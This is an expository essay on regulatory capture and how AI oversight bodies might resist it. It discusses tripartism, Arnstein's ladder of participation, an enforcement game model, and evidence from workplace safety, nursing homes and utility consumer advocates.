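# Designing AI oversight bodies that resist capture through public-interest participation

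## Regulatory capture and the forms of public participation

Governments set up regulators to protect the public from harms that markets leave unchecked, such as unsafe food, dirty air or overpriced electricity. Sometimes a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead. This is called regulatory capture, and scholars have studied it since the 1950s in railways, airlines, banking, oil and medicines. One proposed remedy is to involve public-interest groups, which speak for consumers, affected people or the general public and have no commercial stake in the regulated industry. Such a group may only get to comment on draft rules, or it may become a third party to regulation beside the agency and the firm, with rights of its own, as Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in 1992 under the name tripartism. Governments also have to choose how large a role to give these groups in the bodies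 they are building to oversee artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these bodies are regulators that make or enforce rules. Others are AI safety institutes, which test and study advanced models but usually can't make or enforce rules.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say capture exists when regulation, on paper or in practice, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward what the regulated firms want, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." This is stricter than the usage often heard, which applies the word to any decision that pleases business. Anyone who alleges capture under this definition has to describe the public interest specifically enough that the description could be wrong, show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry, and show that deliberate action by the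 industry plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Few allegations of capture come with enough evidence to establish it. Every rule moves money from some people to others, so critics can nearly always find someone who benefits, but neither a benefit nor a motive proves capture. After large firms had complied with the American workplace standard for cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. He may be right, but a rule can also survive through inertia, because American institutions make any rule hard to change, or because the public likes it. Carpenter and Moss find nothing in Viscusi's evidence that rules out these explanations. They are equally critical of the most quoted document in the field, an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek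 repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would in time come to take "the business and railroad view of things." The letter records an interested party's prediction and is no evidence that the commission later took that view.

Capture also comes in degrees, which affects the remedy. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the rules or replace the agency. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture much rarer than critics suppose. If they are right, repairs such as outside participation are worth trying. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced. Earlier writers had worried mainly about firms using strict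 rules to keep competitors out.

### Why a small industry outweighs a large public

Most theories of capture rest on a problem of collective action. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, explains that when many people would share a benefit, most do nothing, because each gains whether or not they helped to win it and no single person's effort can secure it. Small groups can get around this by rewarding the members who contribute.

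In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler used this imbalance to explain why, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." One example is the American quota on imported oil, which raised the cost of petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 for each of some 205 million Americans, too little to make most people study the quota, let alone organise against it, but refiners gained enough to justify a lobbying campaign. Stigler thought an informed public would have voted the quota out, but that no country can hold a vote on every such question. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, adds that voters who do not follow an issue cannot punish politicians who act against them on it.

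Firms turn this advantage into influence in several ways. The most visible are lobbying, campaign money, and the threat of political or legal retaliation. Officials who came from the industry, or hope to work there next, also have reasons to go easy on it. A third route is a shared outlook. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the classic picture, in which unequal stakes decide who wins, with "cultural" capture, in which an industry's ideas spread through an agency until its officials think as the industry does. Cultural capture is especially hard to prove, since prevailing ideas change for many reasons unrelated to lobbying.

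The remaining route, information capture, matters most for technical subjects. It is influence gained by controlling the technical information a regulator depends on, or by flooding the regulator with it. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how flooding works in US environmental rulemaking. The law requires an agency to consider all the input it receives and sets no limit on how much anyone may send. Companies with engineers and lawyers send letters, follow-up memos, formal comments and petitions for reconsideration. Public-interest groups cannot keep up with the reading, particularly when the issues are too technical to interest donors or the press, so they drop out and the agency then hears mainly from companies.

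This can happen even to an agency staffed entirely by honest officials who are determined to resist it. According to Wagner, it can also happen when nobody is trying to manipulate anything. Such cases fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent, but the public loses just as much.

### How exposed AI regulators are

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists features that make the AI industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, a wide knowledge gap between firms and regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. Two studies have tried to map how AI companies use these advantages.

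For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They showed the interviewees a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|
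| Agenda-setting (steering which problems policymakers discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Information management (withholding or selecting facts) | 9 |
| Social or technical status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Some of the agenda-setting was crude, such as the argument that any regulation would hand victory to China. Describing a subtler approach, a former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared the experience to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Only one expert mentioned information overload, the tactic Wagner describes. Information capture in AI seems to have relied more on companies withholding information, such as the contents of training data.

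Most of the interviewees did not think US AI policy was already captured, but most feared corrosive capture, which leaves regulation weak or absent. They also gave 14 different answers when asked what AI regulation should achieve, so they had no agreed account of the public interest, which is the first thing required to establish capture.

The study has clear limits, most of which Wei and colleagues acknowledge. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers recruited part of it through their own contacts. None of the participants worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The study focused on the United States, and at that date the US, the UK and the EU were not enforcing any rules on such models. The table of channels may have prompted some of the answers. The counts record the number of interviews in which a channel came up as important, not how much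 it influenced decisions.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a pool that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three global AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Two people read each article. The study found 249 instances of these mechanisms, most often attempts to shape public debate and ways of evading or reinterpreting existing law. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

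These numbers should be read with caution because they depend on the readers' judgment and the choice of articles. Before they discussed their differences, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had none in common. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. Some of the 27 mechanisms, such as hyping a technology or disregarding copyright law, may be objectionable without influencing any regulator. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their list is best used as a guide to where to look for capture.

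AI companies' spending on lobbying is on the public record. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that the AI developer OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on US federal lobbying to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, while its rival Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, put Meta's spending at $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. These sums are evidence that the companies are trying to influence policy, but they don't establish whether any rule changed as a result.

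### Participation and tokenism

A regulator that hears mainly one side can let in the other and still give it very little influence. The classic statement of this problem is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation. She sorted the schemes of the time into eight rungs according to how much power citizens had over the result. The two lowest, manipulation and therapy, are not participation, because officials use the meetings to win support or to "cure" the people who attend. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. Citizens at these levels may hear, speak and even advise, and officials record that they took part, but officials keep the right to decide and can ignore what they are told. Arnstein calls this tokenism. The top three rungs are the only ones where citizens negotiate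 binding terms (partnership), hold most of the seats (delegated power) or run the programme themselves (citizen control).

One of Arnstein's cases shows how tokenism and information capture work together. At a planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents discussed where to put six small playgrounds. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, and the plan gave four playgrounds to the white district and two to the black one. When black representatives objected, a city official replied with a long technical account of costs per square foot and available land. Most of the residents could not follow it, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see fairer options within the budget.

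Consultation is not always empty, though. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein also admits that the ladder is a simplification, that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, and that real life might have 150 rungs. The ladder suits a regulator only in part. Nobody proposes that citizens should run the testing of AI models, so the top rung is a poor target. The useful part is the line between tokenism and partnership, and four questions help to find it in any given scheme:

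1. Can participants see the evidence? The residents of Providence had no way to check the official's figures. Outsiders to AI regulation are in the same position if test results and training data stay between the developer and the regulator.
2. Can they speak before the decision? Arnstein found that people who learn of a plan late have little chance to change it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the stage before anyone drafts a law might matter most of all, because it fixes the framing.
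3. Do they get a reasoned reply? A duty to consider what people say is weaker than a duty to explain why the regulator rejected it.
4. Can they challenge the result? This usually depends on standing, the legal right to bring a case to court, though an appeal to another official body may also serve.

A scheme that meets all four criteria may still change nothing, so the actual decisions must be checked as well. Participants also need money to use their rights. Arnstein noticed that the influence of advisory committees depended largely on whether their members had technical help and an organised community behind them. Wagner's account supports this, since full access to the evidence does little for a group with nobody to read it. Bagley, in *The Procedure Fetish*, is even more sceptical, arguing that procedural rules discourage capture less directly than lawyers tend to assume.

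The capacity in which a person takes part also matters. An expert member serves in a personal capacity. The regulator chooses them for their knowledge, expects their honest individual judgement and can require them to disclose financial ties. A representative openly speaks for an interest and answers to the people who share it. A chemist without industry funding therefore does not necessarily speak for consumers, and a consumer advocate who joins a committee is still an advocate rather than a neutral scientist. Arnstein describes boards on which officials placed a few hand-picked "worthy" poor people, who answered to no constituency and could easily be outvoted by the other members.

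In AI, even the independence of experts needs checking. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at an academic conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and learning that a large share of them had.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Public-interest groups may support the same rules as the industry they are meant to counterbalance. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern after the Baptists and bootleggers who both supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists objected to the sales on moral grounds, while the bootleggers wanted their legal competitors closed for a day. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the idea to AI. It casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and accepts that they are mostly sincere. The bootleggers are the large AI companies,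 which face fierce competition and could use costly rules to hold back smaller rivals. The advocates' moral case makes the rules respectable, and the companies' technical knowledge lets them shape the details. Writing in Reason, Yandle makes a similar point about OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's call for an agency to license AI systems.

The logic is sound, but it fits only capture by companies that want stricter rules, and the evidence on AI points mostly to companies trying to block rules. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that political funds backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were spending heavily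 in the 2026 midterm elections to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. Companies that want stricter laws do not usually campaign against them, although a company could fight most rules and still welcome one that hurts its rivals.

R Street concludes that private governance, through insurers and voluntary standards bodies, would be safer than public regulation, but the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought private auditors and standards bodies could be captured too. R Street's argument is more useful as a warning about which groups get a seat. An advocate's sincerity does not show who would gain from the rule they want. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that activists, who may value safety or the environment more than the public does, can also capture a regulator. A regulator that admits public-interest groups therefore has good reason to ask who funds them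 and to admit several that disagree with one another.

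## The tripartism proposal of Ayres and Braithwaite

Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian sociologist, set out tripartism in an article, *Tripartism* (1991), and then in a chapter of their book, *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted agencies and firms to cooperate more, but they saw that cooperation also makes capture easier. They proposed letting a public-interest group act against a lawbreaking firm when the agency fails to.

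### Why cooperation invites capture

An agency that strictly enforces every rule often gets poor results. Officials who know a firm well can overlook a trivial breach in return for an improvement that no rule requires. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend that officials begin with persuasion, and move up to penalties and finally the loss of a licence only when a firm does not respond. This "enforcement pyramid" requires wide discretion, because officials must decide how severe to be with each firm. It also works better when officials and firms expect to keep dealing with each other, since a firm has little reason to earn the trust of an inspector it will never see again.

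The same conditions also favor capture and bribery. An official and a manager who meet every month can gradually learn whether the other is open to a corrupt bargain, and both can profit from it repeatedly. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had studied 96 Australian regulators and found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same companies, and hired many inspectors from the industry. These agencies may have learned to solve problems without going to court, or the companies may have captured them.

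Governments usually respond to the risk of capture by rotating staff, giving one agency several industries to oversee, or narrowing officials' discretion. All these measures also damage cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted officials to keep wide discretion and somebody outside the agency to watch how they use it.

### The rights of the third party

Under tripartism, a public-interest group receives three rights:

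1. The group and all its members can see all the information the regulator has.
2. The group has a seat at the table when the agency and the firm negotiate.
3. The group has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the regulatory law.

Workplace safety is the simplest example. An elected union safety representative would walk round the site with the government inspector, ask questions at the closing meeting, and receive the report and any later letters. If the inspector failed to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative could take the enforcement action instead. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, most Australian states had recently reformed their safety laws along roughly these lines.

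Some evidence suggests that having a seat in negotiations helps a group. Robert Kagan found that during the US wage and price freeze of 1971, applicants were twice as likely to get an accommodating answer if they came in person as if they wrote. This was true of small businesses, giant corporations and unions. But a firm can ignore a group that can only talk, so Ayres and Braithwaite treat the right to sue as the reason others will listen. They expect groups to use it rarely, because a lawsuit costs more than a negotiation and usually gives the group less influence over the result.

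The proposal falls short on one of the four questions that separate tokenism from real power. The group can see the evidence, speak before the decision and challenge the result, but the agency does not have to explain why it rejected the group's arguments. The group's right to information also covers only what the regulator has, so a firm that withholds facts from the regulator keeps them from the group as well. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described this kind of withholding in AI.

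Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism for enforcing existing laws. They thought a single group was too narrow a basis for writing new rules, and noted that critics had called the US Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rulemaking a "closed shop".

Ayres and Braithwaite also decline to define the public interest in advance. For each law, they would look for the group best able to fight for the interest that the law protects. That might be an environmental group or a trade union, but it could also be the association of car rental firms for a law on car quality, or the flour millers where a cosy arrangement keeps wheat expensive. These trade associations have a commercial stake, so they are not public-interest groups in the usual sense, but they may well have more knowledge and money than any consumer group. However, flour millers who want cheap wheat do not necessarily want cheap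 flour, so their help would need limits.

In the simplest version, a single group holds the role, and competition keeps the firm from capturing it. Rival groups can try to replace it, and its own members can vote out a representative who becomes too friendly with the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite call this contestability, after an economic theory in which a firm with few rivals keeps its prices low because a new one might enter the market.

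Braithwaite had seen something similar in the early 1980s as head of the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations. The federation could afford to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. On many others it declined a seat "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committees knew it might still join. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that few real markets are contestable, which weakens their comparison with markets. Ayres's own research on airline routes was among the studies that cast doubt on the theory of contestable markets.

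### The enforcement game

Ayres and Braithwaite start their analysis of capture from a model by the political scientist John Scholz. In the model, a firm chooses whether to comply with the purpose of a law or evade it, and the agency chooses whether to enforce the law flexibly or to the letter. In Scholz's example of sulphur pollution, the agency tries to remove as many tons as possible and the firm tries to keep its costs down.

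| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

Whatever the other does, the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict and the firm saves $1 million by evading. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both follow these incentives, they end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million.

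The general version uses four payoffs. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets S, the sucker's payoff, and the other gets T, for temptation. T is the largest, followed by R, P and S.

Repeated dealings can solve the dilemma. A player using the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Cheating then brings an immediate gain but a later loss, so cooperation survives if both sides care enough about the future. Cooperation also depends on the agency retaliating when a firm cheats, and capture can remove the agency's reason to do so.

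### When capture harms and when it helps

Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture by α, the weight an agency gives to the firm's payoff. The public's payoff gets the remaining weight, 1 − α. At α = 0 the agency cares only about the public benefits of enforcement, and at α = 1 it wants exactly what the firm wants.

Capture affects two of the agency's decisions. When a firm complies, the agency can still treat it harshly and demand more. Its gain from doing so is

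α(S − R) + (1 − α)(T − R).

The first term is the firm's loss and the second is the public's gain, each with its weight. When a firm cheats, the agency can retaliate, and its gain is

α(P − T) + (1 − α)(P − S).

Both gains shrink as α rises, and the effect of capture depends on which reaches zero first. Two sets of invented payoffs show the difference.

| | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0 |
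|---|---|---|
| Retaliating against a cheating firm stops paying at | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
| Harshness towards a complying firm stops paying at | α = 0.4 | α = 0.25 |

With the first set, the gain from retaliation is −4α + (1 − α), or 1 − 5α, which reaches zero at α = 0.2. The gain from harshness is −3α + 2(1 − α), or 2 − 5α, which reaches zero at α = 0.4. Increasing capture therefore protects cheating firms before it benefits honest ones.

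With the second set, the order is reversed. Between α = 0.25 and α = 0.5, the agency no longer wants to treat a complying firm harshly, but it will still punish one that cheats. Capture does good in this range because the firm's best choice is then to comply, and both sides get 3 where they might otherwise have got 2.

Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish three kinds of capture by where the two sides start and where they finish.

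| Kind of capture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | Firm complies, agency is flexible | Firm cheats, agency tolerates it |
| Zero-sum | Firm evades, agency enforces to the letter | Firm cheats, agency tolerates it |
| Efficient | Firm evades, agency enforces to the letter | Firm complies, agency is flexible |

Inefficient capture always reduces the total payoff. With the first set of payoffs, the firm's payoff rises from 3 to 5 while the public's falls from 3 to 0, so the total falls from 6 to 5. Zero-sum capture benefits the firm at the public's expense, but despite its name the total can change. It stays at 4 with the second set and rises from 2 to 5 with the first. Ayres and Braithwaite suspect that in fields such as pollution the public usually loses more than the firm gains. They consider the transfer unfair either way, because it rewards cheats over honest competitors.

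Efficient capture leaves both the firm and the agency better off. *Overcoming Barriers to Better Regulation* (1993), a review essay on the book, explains that this happens because a firm can force the agency to consider costs it had disregarded. Efficient capture does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which covers only regulation that moves away from the public interest. An agency that learns what its demands cost a firm and stops making pointless ones is regulating better.

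The beneficial range can also vanish. If 25 tons of sulphur are worth $1 million, Scholz's figures put both thresholds at α = 1/3, so lobbying that stopped the agency from being harsh would also stop it from retaliating. The book's claim that capture is desirable up to α = 0.5 also fails for some payoffs. At α = 0.5 an agency cares equally about the firm and the public, but with the first set of payoffs it would forgive a cheat, because punishment lowers the combined total from 5 to 2. A firm that knew this would cheat. *Tripartism* concedes in its notes that capture can remove both incentives at once.

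Nobody can measure α in a real agency, and a firm that has lobbied its way into the beneficial range may gain by going further. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite rely partly on a professional culture in which officials would come to think it as shameful to squeeze a cooperative firm as to let a cheating one go unpunished. They also argue that it should take less lobbying to persuade an agency to be fair than to ignore cheating.

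Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, builds on this analysis and argues that researchers should study when close relations between an agency and an industry help and when they do harm. One example is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which promised airlines and their staff that they would usually escape penalties if they reported their own safety problems. It received roughly 900,000 reports, many with information it could not have obtained otherwise. Fatal accidents fell, but Reiss does not claim that the programme caused this, since many other things also changed. Yet agency officials also let Southwest Airlines fly aircraft that breached a safety directive, and warned the airline of coming inspections. The two episodes show that closeness alone is a poor guide to whether the public gains or loses.

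### What a third party changes

A public-interest group with the right to prosecute can punish a cheating firm even if the agency will not. It can also expose the officials who ignored the cheating. The following illustrative calculation uses the payoffs above.

Suppose an agency is so captured that it never acts, and that a group successfully prosecutes a cheating firm with probability q. The firm gets P if the group succeeds and T if it does not, so on average cheating brings (1 − q)T + qP. Complying brings R. Cheating stops paying when

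q > (T − R) / (T − P).

The threshold for q is one half with either set of payoffs. That is hard to reach, because q covers every step from discovering the breach to winning the case. A group that detected 60% of breaches, could afford to pursue half of those and won 80% of its cases would succeed against only 24% of cheats. Heavier penalties would lower the threshold. With the first set of payoffs, a penalty that left the cheat with −3 instead of 1 would reduce it to one quarter.

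Mistaken prosecutions make deterrence harder. If the group also prosecuted one complying firm in five and forced it down to S, the threshold with the first set would rise from 0.5 to 0.65. A group that prosecuted at random could never deter cheating, because a cheating firm does better than an honest one whether or not the group prosecutes. The group therefore needs the right to information for its right to prosecute to deter cheating.

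Ayres and Braithwaite base their own argument on the cost of lobbying. A firm facing N groups with the right to enforce the law must capture all of them as well as the agency, because any one of them can bring a case. If each group costs as much to capture as the agency, the firm must spend N + 1 times as much as it would to capture the agency alone, while the gain from cheating stays the same. Some activists may be impossible to capture. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner, whom they think no company would be foolish enough to try to bribe.

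This argument applies only to groups that would actually sue, since ten groups without lawyers add nothing to the firm's costs. It also applies less well to the simplest version of tripartism, in which one group holds the role. If only that group has the information and the standing, a firm has to capture two bodies, and the extra protection depends on how quickly a rival group can replace the captured one.

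### Evidence from workplaces and nursing homes

Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical" and say that tripartism "is not a practical proposal ready for implementation". However, they drew on fieldwork about similar arrangements.

The most detailed example came from California, where Rees, in *Reforming the Workplace*, studied a programme that involved unions, management and the state's workplace safety agency. Committees of workers and managers met weekly and settled most problems by common sense, without asking whether any rule applied. This was valuable because the programme's designers estimated that enforcing the rules could prevent only 40 to 60% of the injuries that led to lost working time.

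In serious disagreements, however, managers agreed only to changes that the workers could show the rules required, though the committee could call in a government umpire. One labour representative described a manager who announced decisions without explaining them, because an explanation would have weakened the manager's position. A duty to give reasons, which tripartism lacks, would have helped here.

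As Ayres and Braithwaite argue, these committees are evidence that workers and managers can solve problems together. But their chapter gives no injury rates for the sites. The programme also grew out of a policy of trusting industries with proven safety records, so employers with worse records might have behaved differently.

Boden's *Unlocking OSHA's Potential* reports that studies of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) consistently found that its inspections had little or no effect on injury rates. One study of California's state-run programme found a 2 to 3% fall in injuries that led to lost workdays. These results give governments a reason to try something else, but they do not show that worker committees do better.

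By contrast, a later study by Scholz compared 34 US states and found that OSHA enforcement was less effective at preventing injuries where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that poor enforcement may have caused the involvement, since Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints that workers filed. They add that a right to complain is very far from a seat at the table. Both replies are reasonable, and they mean that the study cannot settle the question, but they do not provide a better study in favour of tripartism.

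Braithwaite also studied nursing homes, choosing them as a hard test of tripartism. Residents are often poor, ill and afraid to complain, and inspectors in the United States had recorded that 38% were physically restrained. If tripartism could work there, it could probably work elsewhere. Under the proposal, an elected residents' council would be a main source of information for inspectors, help negotiate the home's plan for fixing problems, and have the power to take enforcement action, with lawyers paid by the state. Residents can notice daily problems, such as cold food, that an inspector who may visit only once a year could miss.

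By 1992 most nursing homes in the United States and Australia had a residents' council. Regulators, campaigners and leaders of the profession had persuaded the best homes to set one up, and others followed to protect their reputations. The number of councils is weak evidence of their influence, and Ayres and Braithwaite do not report that the councils had acquired all three rights. They wrote that tripartism in nursing homes might prove politically unachievable, or might fail if achieved.

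The campaign against restraints in nursing homes is a more encouraging case, though the campaigners had none of the powers that tripartism would give a third party. An American coalition for nursing home reform publicised homes that had stopped tying residents down. When New Hampshire's industry association promised to make the state free of restraints, it credited the campaign. Vermont's senior regulator then claimed that restraint use there had fallen by half in a year. The coalition published that figure in its own newsletter, and changes in professional opinion may explain part of the fall.

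John Braithwaite has since become more categorical, stating on his website that without at least one third party, regulation will be "captured and corrupted by money power". The studies listed there as evidence, including a review of what deters corporate crime, concern responsive regulation in general. None tests what happens when a public-interest group receives the three rights.

### Who chooses the group

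In the simplest version, the state or a council of public-interest groups chooses which group gets the seat. A government close to the industry could choose a harmless group, which would then approve bargains that the agency and the firm would have made anyway.

Ayres and Braithwaite would exclude groups that lack democratic constitutions and replace those that lose public support. They also mention two ways to take the choice of groups away from officials. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers proposed that political parties state in their election programmes which groups they would admit and on what terms. Philippe Schmitter proposed giving every citizen a voucher to give to a group they favour, so that the state could admit the groups that collected the most vouchers.

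Either method would make it harder for an agency to pick its own critic. But few voters choose a party for its policy on seats in nursing home regulation, and vouchers would favour famous groups over competent ones. Stigler's argument that the public cannot vote on every regulatory question also applies to choosing the groups.

### Captured groups and zealous groups

Giving a group power also makes it worth capturing. Contestability is meant to deal with this, but it depends on people reading the group's reports and objecting, and Olson's theory of collective action suggests that most will leave this to others. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that a few are enough. At the Australian consumer federation, most members never read their representatives' reports on committee meetings, but staff and the executive did, and members occasionally removed a representative. This evidence is one insider's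 recollection of one organisation, and a few readers may plausibly be enough in a federation with paid staff, but less so in a small group that depends on its leader.

The opposite danger is a group that attacks firms whether or not they comply. Campaigners may enjoy a fight, and a group that becomes conciliatory can lose members and donations. Ayres and Braithwaite think exclusion causes much of this behaviour. An excluded group cannot tell which firms are cheating, and it takes any victory it can get because it may never have another chance. Once included, it can distinguish cheats from honest firms and gain more from a long relationship. Ayres and Braithwaite point to the Australian and Swedish trade union confederations, which were powerful and usually preferred negotiation.

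The theory supports only part of this argument. In a single round of the game, even a perfectly informed group does better by demanding strict enforcement. Information makes the group more cooperative only if it expects to deal with the same firms again and values what it could lose. The evidence on the Australian unions comes largely from one author's four years observing their leaders on a government advisory council. Unlike many environmental groups, large unions also have members whose jobs depend on the firms.

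But even an extreme group may bring the result closer to the law. Suppose the law sets a standard of 100, the agency argues for that standard, the firm argues for 80, and they settle halfway at 90. If a group as strong as the firm joins and asks for 120, the midpoint between the group and the firm is 100. The group would have to ask for more than 140 to leave the result further from the law than before. A firm can also appeal to the courts against demands that go beyond the law. The groups Ayres and Braithwaite knew about were seldom so strong. They conclude from Rees and other fieldwork that weakness, disorganisation and apathy are bigger problems than zeal.

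### Influence that nobody buys

*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a 1993 critique in *Critical Review*, objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtle and varied interest groups' influence can be. It concludes that their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

The objection is right about a real weakness in the game. Firms in the game buy influence from one body at a time, and the price rises with each new group, but cultural capture does not work that way. If officials and campaigners trained at the same universities and absorbed the same ideas about what is good for the economy, adding more campaigners does not raise the firm's costs. The game also leaves out cases where a public-interest group and a company want the same rule for different reasons, as Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers did.

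Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated part of this critique. They accept that an industry's outlook can spread without lobbying, and that officials who dislike conflict may be lenient with firms. A third-party group helps with the second problem, because leniency would then bring those officials into conflict with that group. Admitting several groups that disagree would help against a shared outlook, but the three rights don't guarantee this. The critique goes too far if it means that outside groups can't improve regulation at all, because a group that shares many of an industry's assumptions may still report a firm that breaks a clear rule.

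### Delay and cost

A third party can slow decisions down. Officials and managers may also speak less freely in front of a campaigner, and every negotiation needs another person who understands the subject. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that excluding the public-interest group also causes delays. A firm may agree a pollution plan with the agency and buy the equipment, and then an environmental group may discover the plan and start a protest that forces the agency to demand something else. They would also let groups stay away from negotiations where little is at stake or where they trust the other two sides.

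This is a good argument for consulting a group before the firm spends its money. It does not show that tripartism is faster overall, and Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that they did not compare its costs with those of ordinary regulation. They thought researchers would have to make that comparison locally, for instance by comparing the 14,000 workplace safety representatives in the Australian state of Victoria with its 200 government inspectors.

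The group's own costs may matter more. Ayres and Braithwaite said that tripartism would not work where the weaker party has neither power nor information of its own. They wanted the state to pay for lawyers and technical advisers, and doubted that most safety representatives would take legal action against their own employer without such help. Even with it, they did not expect consumer representatives to match an industry's engineers on a committee that writes product standards. They thought outside groups could realistically hope to become "credible watchdogs", able to understand what was happening and raise the alarm. Publicly funded advocates in utility regulation are one attempt to pay for that work.

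## Publicly funded consumer advocates in utility and insurance regulation

Since the 1970s, most US states have set up an office to argue for consumers when electricity and gas companies ask to raise their prices. These publicly funded advocates directly address Olson's collective action problem, because the state hires the lawyers and economists that no single household would pay for. Researchers have also measured whether the advocates change regulators' decisions, which is rarely done for outside participation.

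### How a rate review works

In much of the United States, a private company has a monopoly on delivering electricity in its area, and a state public utility commission decides what it may charge. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) describes the procedure. The company submits its costs, usually for a single "test year". The commission decides which costs are prudent and sets prices to cover them, plus a return on the company's capital, such as its power lines and substations. A company with $10 billion of capital and an overall return of 8% may collect $800 million a year from customers to pay its lenders and shareholders.

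The lenders' share is fairly easy to work out from the interest on the company's debts, but the shareholders' share, called the return on equity, is much harder. In theory it is the return investors need before they will put money into the company, but nobody can observe it directly. Companies and consumer groups often use the same financial models but reach very different answers because they start from different assumptions. Shareholders typically provide about half the capital, so for the company in the example each percentage point of return on equity is worth $50 million a year.

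Commissioners have a lot of freedom in setting rates. The New Mexico commission once described this freedom as a "zone of reasonableness" between confiscating the company's assets and extorting money from its customers. Commissioners also depend on the company for most of the facts, which exposes them to information capture.

### What an advocate may do

*The Increasingly Complex Role of the Utility Consumer Advocate* (Katz and Schneider, 2020) traces consumer advocate offices to the energy crisis of the 1970s, when bills rose sharply and utility companies brought lawyers and experts to hearings while their customers had neither. Katz and Schneider, who both ran such offices, count them in more than 40 states and the District of Columbia. Most are separate from the utility commission.

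An advocate has no vote on the decision. According to Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, it has these powers instead:

- It receives all the filings and evidence that the company gives the commission.
- It can call its own witnesses and contest the claims of the company or the commission's staff.
- It can negotiate with the company and put a joint proposal to the commission.
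- It can appeal to the state courts.

These powers work because the commission's decision must have a reasonable basis in the evidence. When the advocate and the company disagree, the commissioners have to explain why one position is more reasonable than the other. If they don't, a court may overturn the decision as arbitrary. Tripartism does not include this duty to explain, but it would give a power to prosecute that utility advocates lack.

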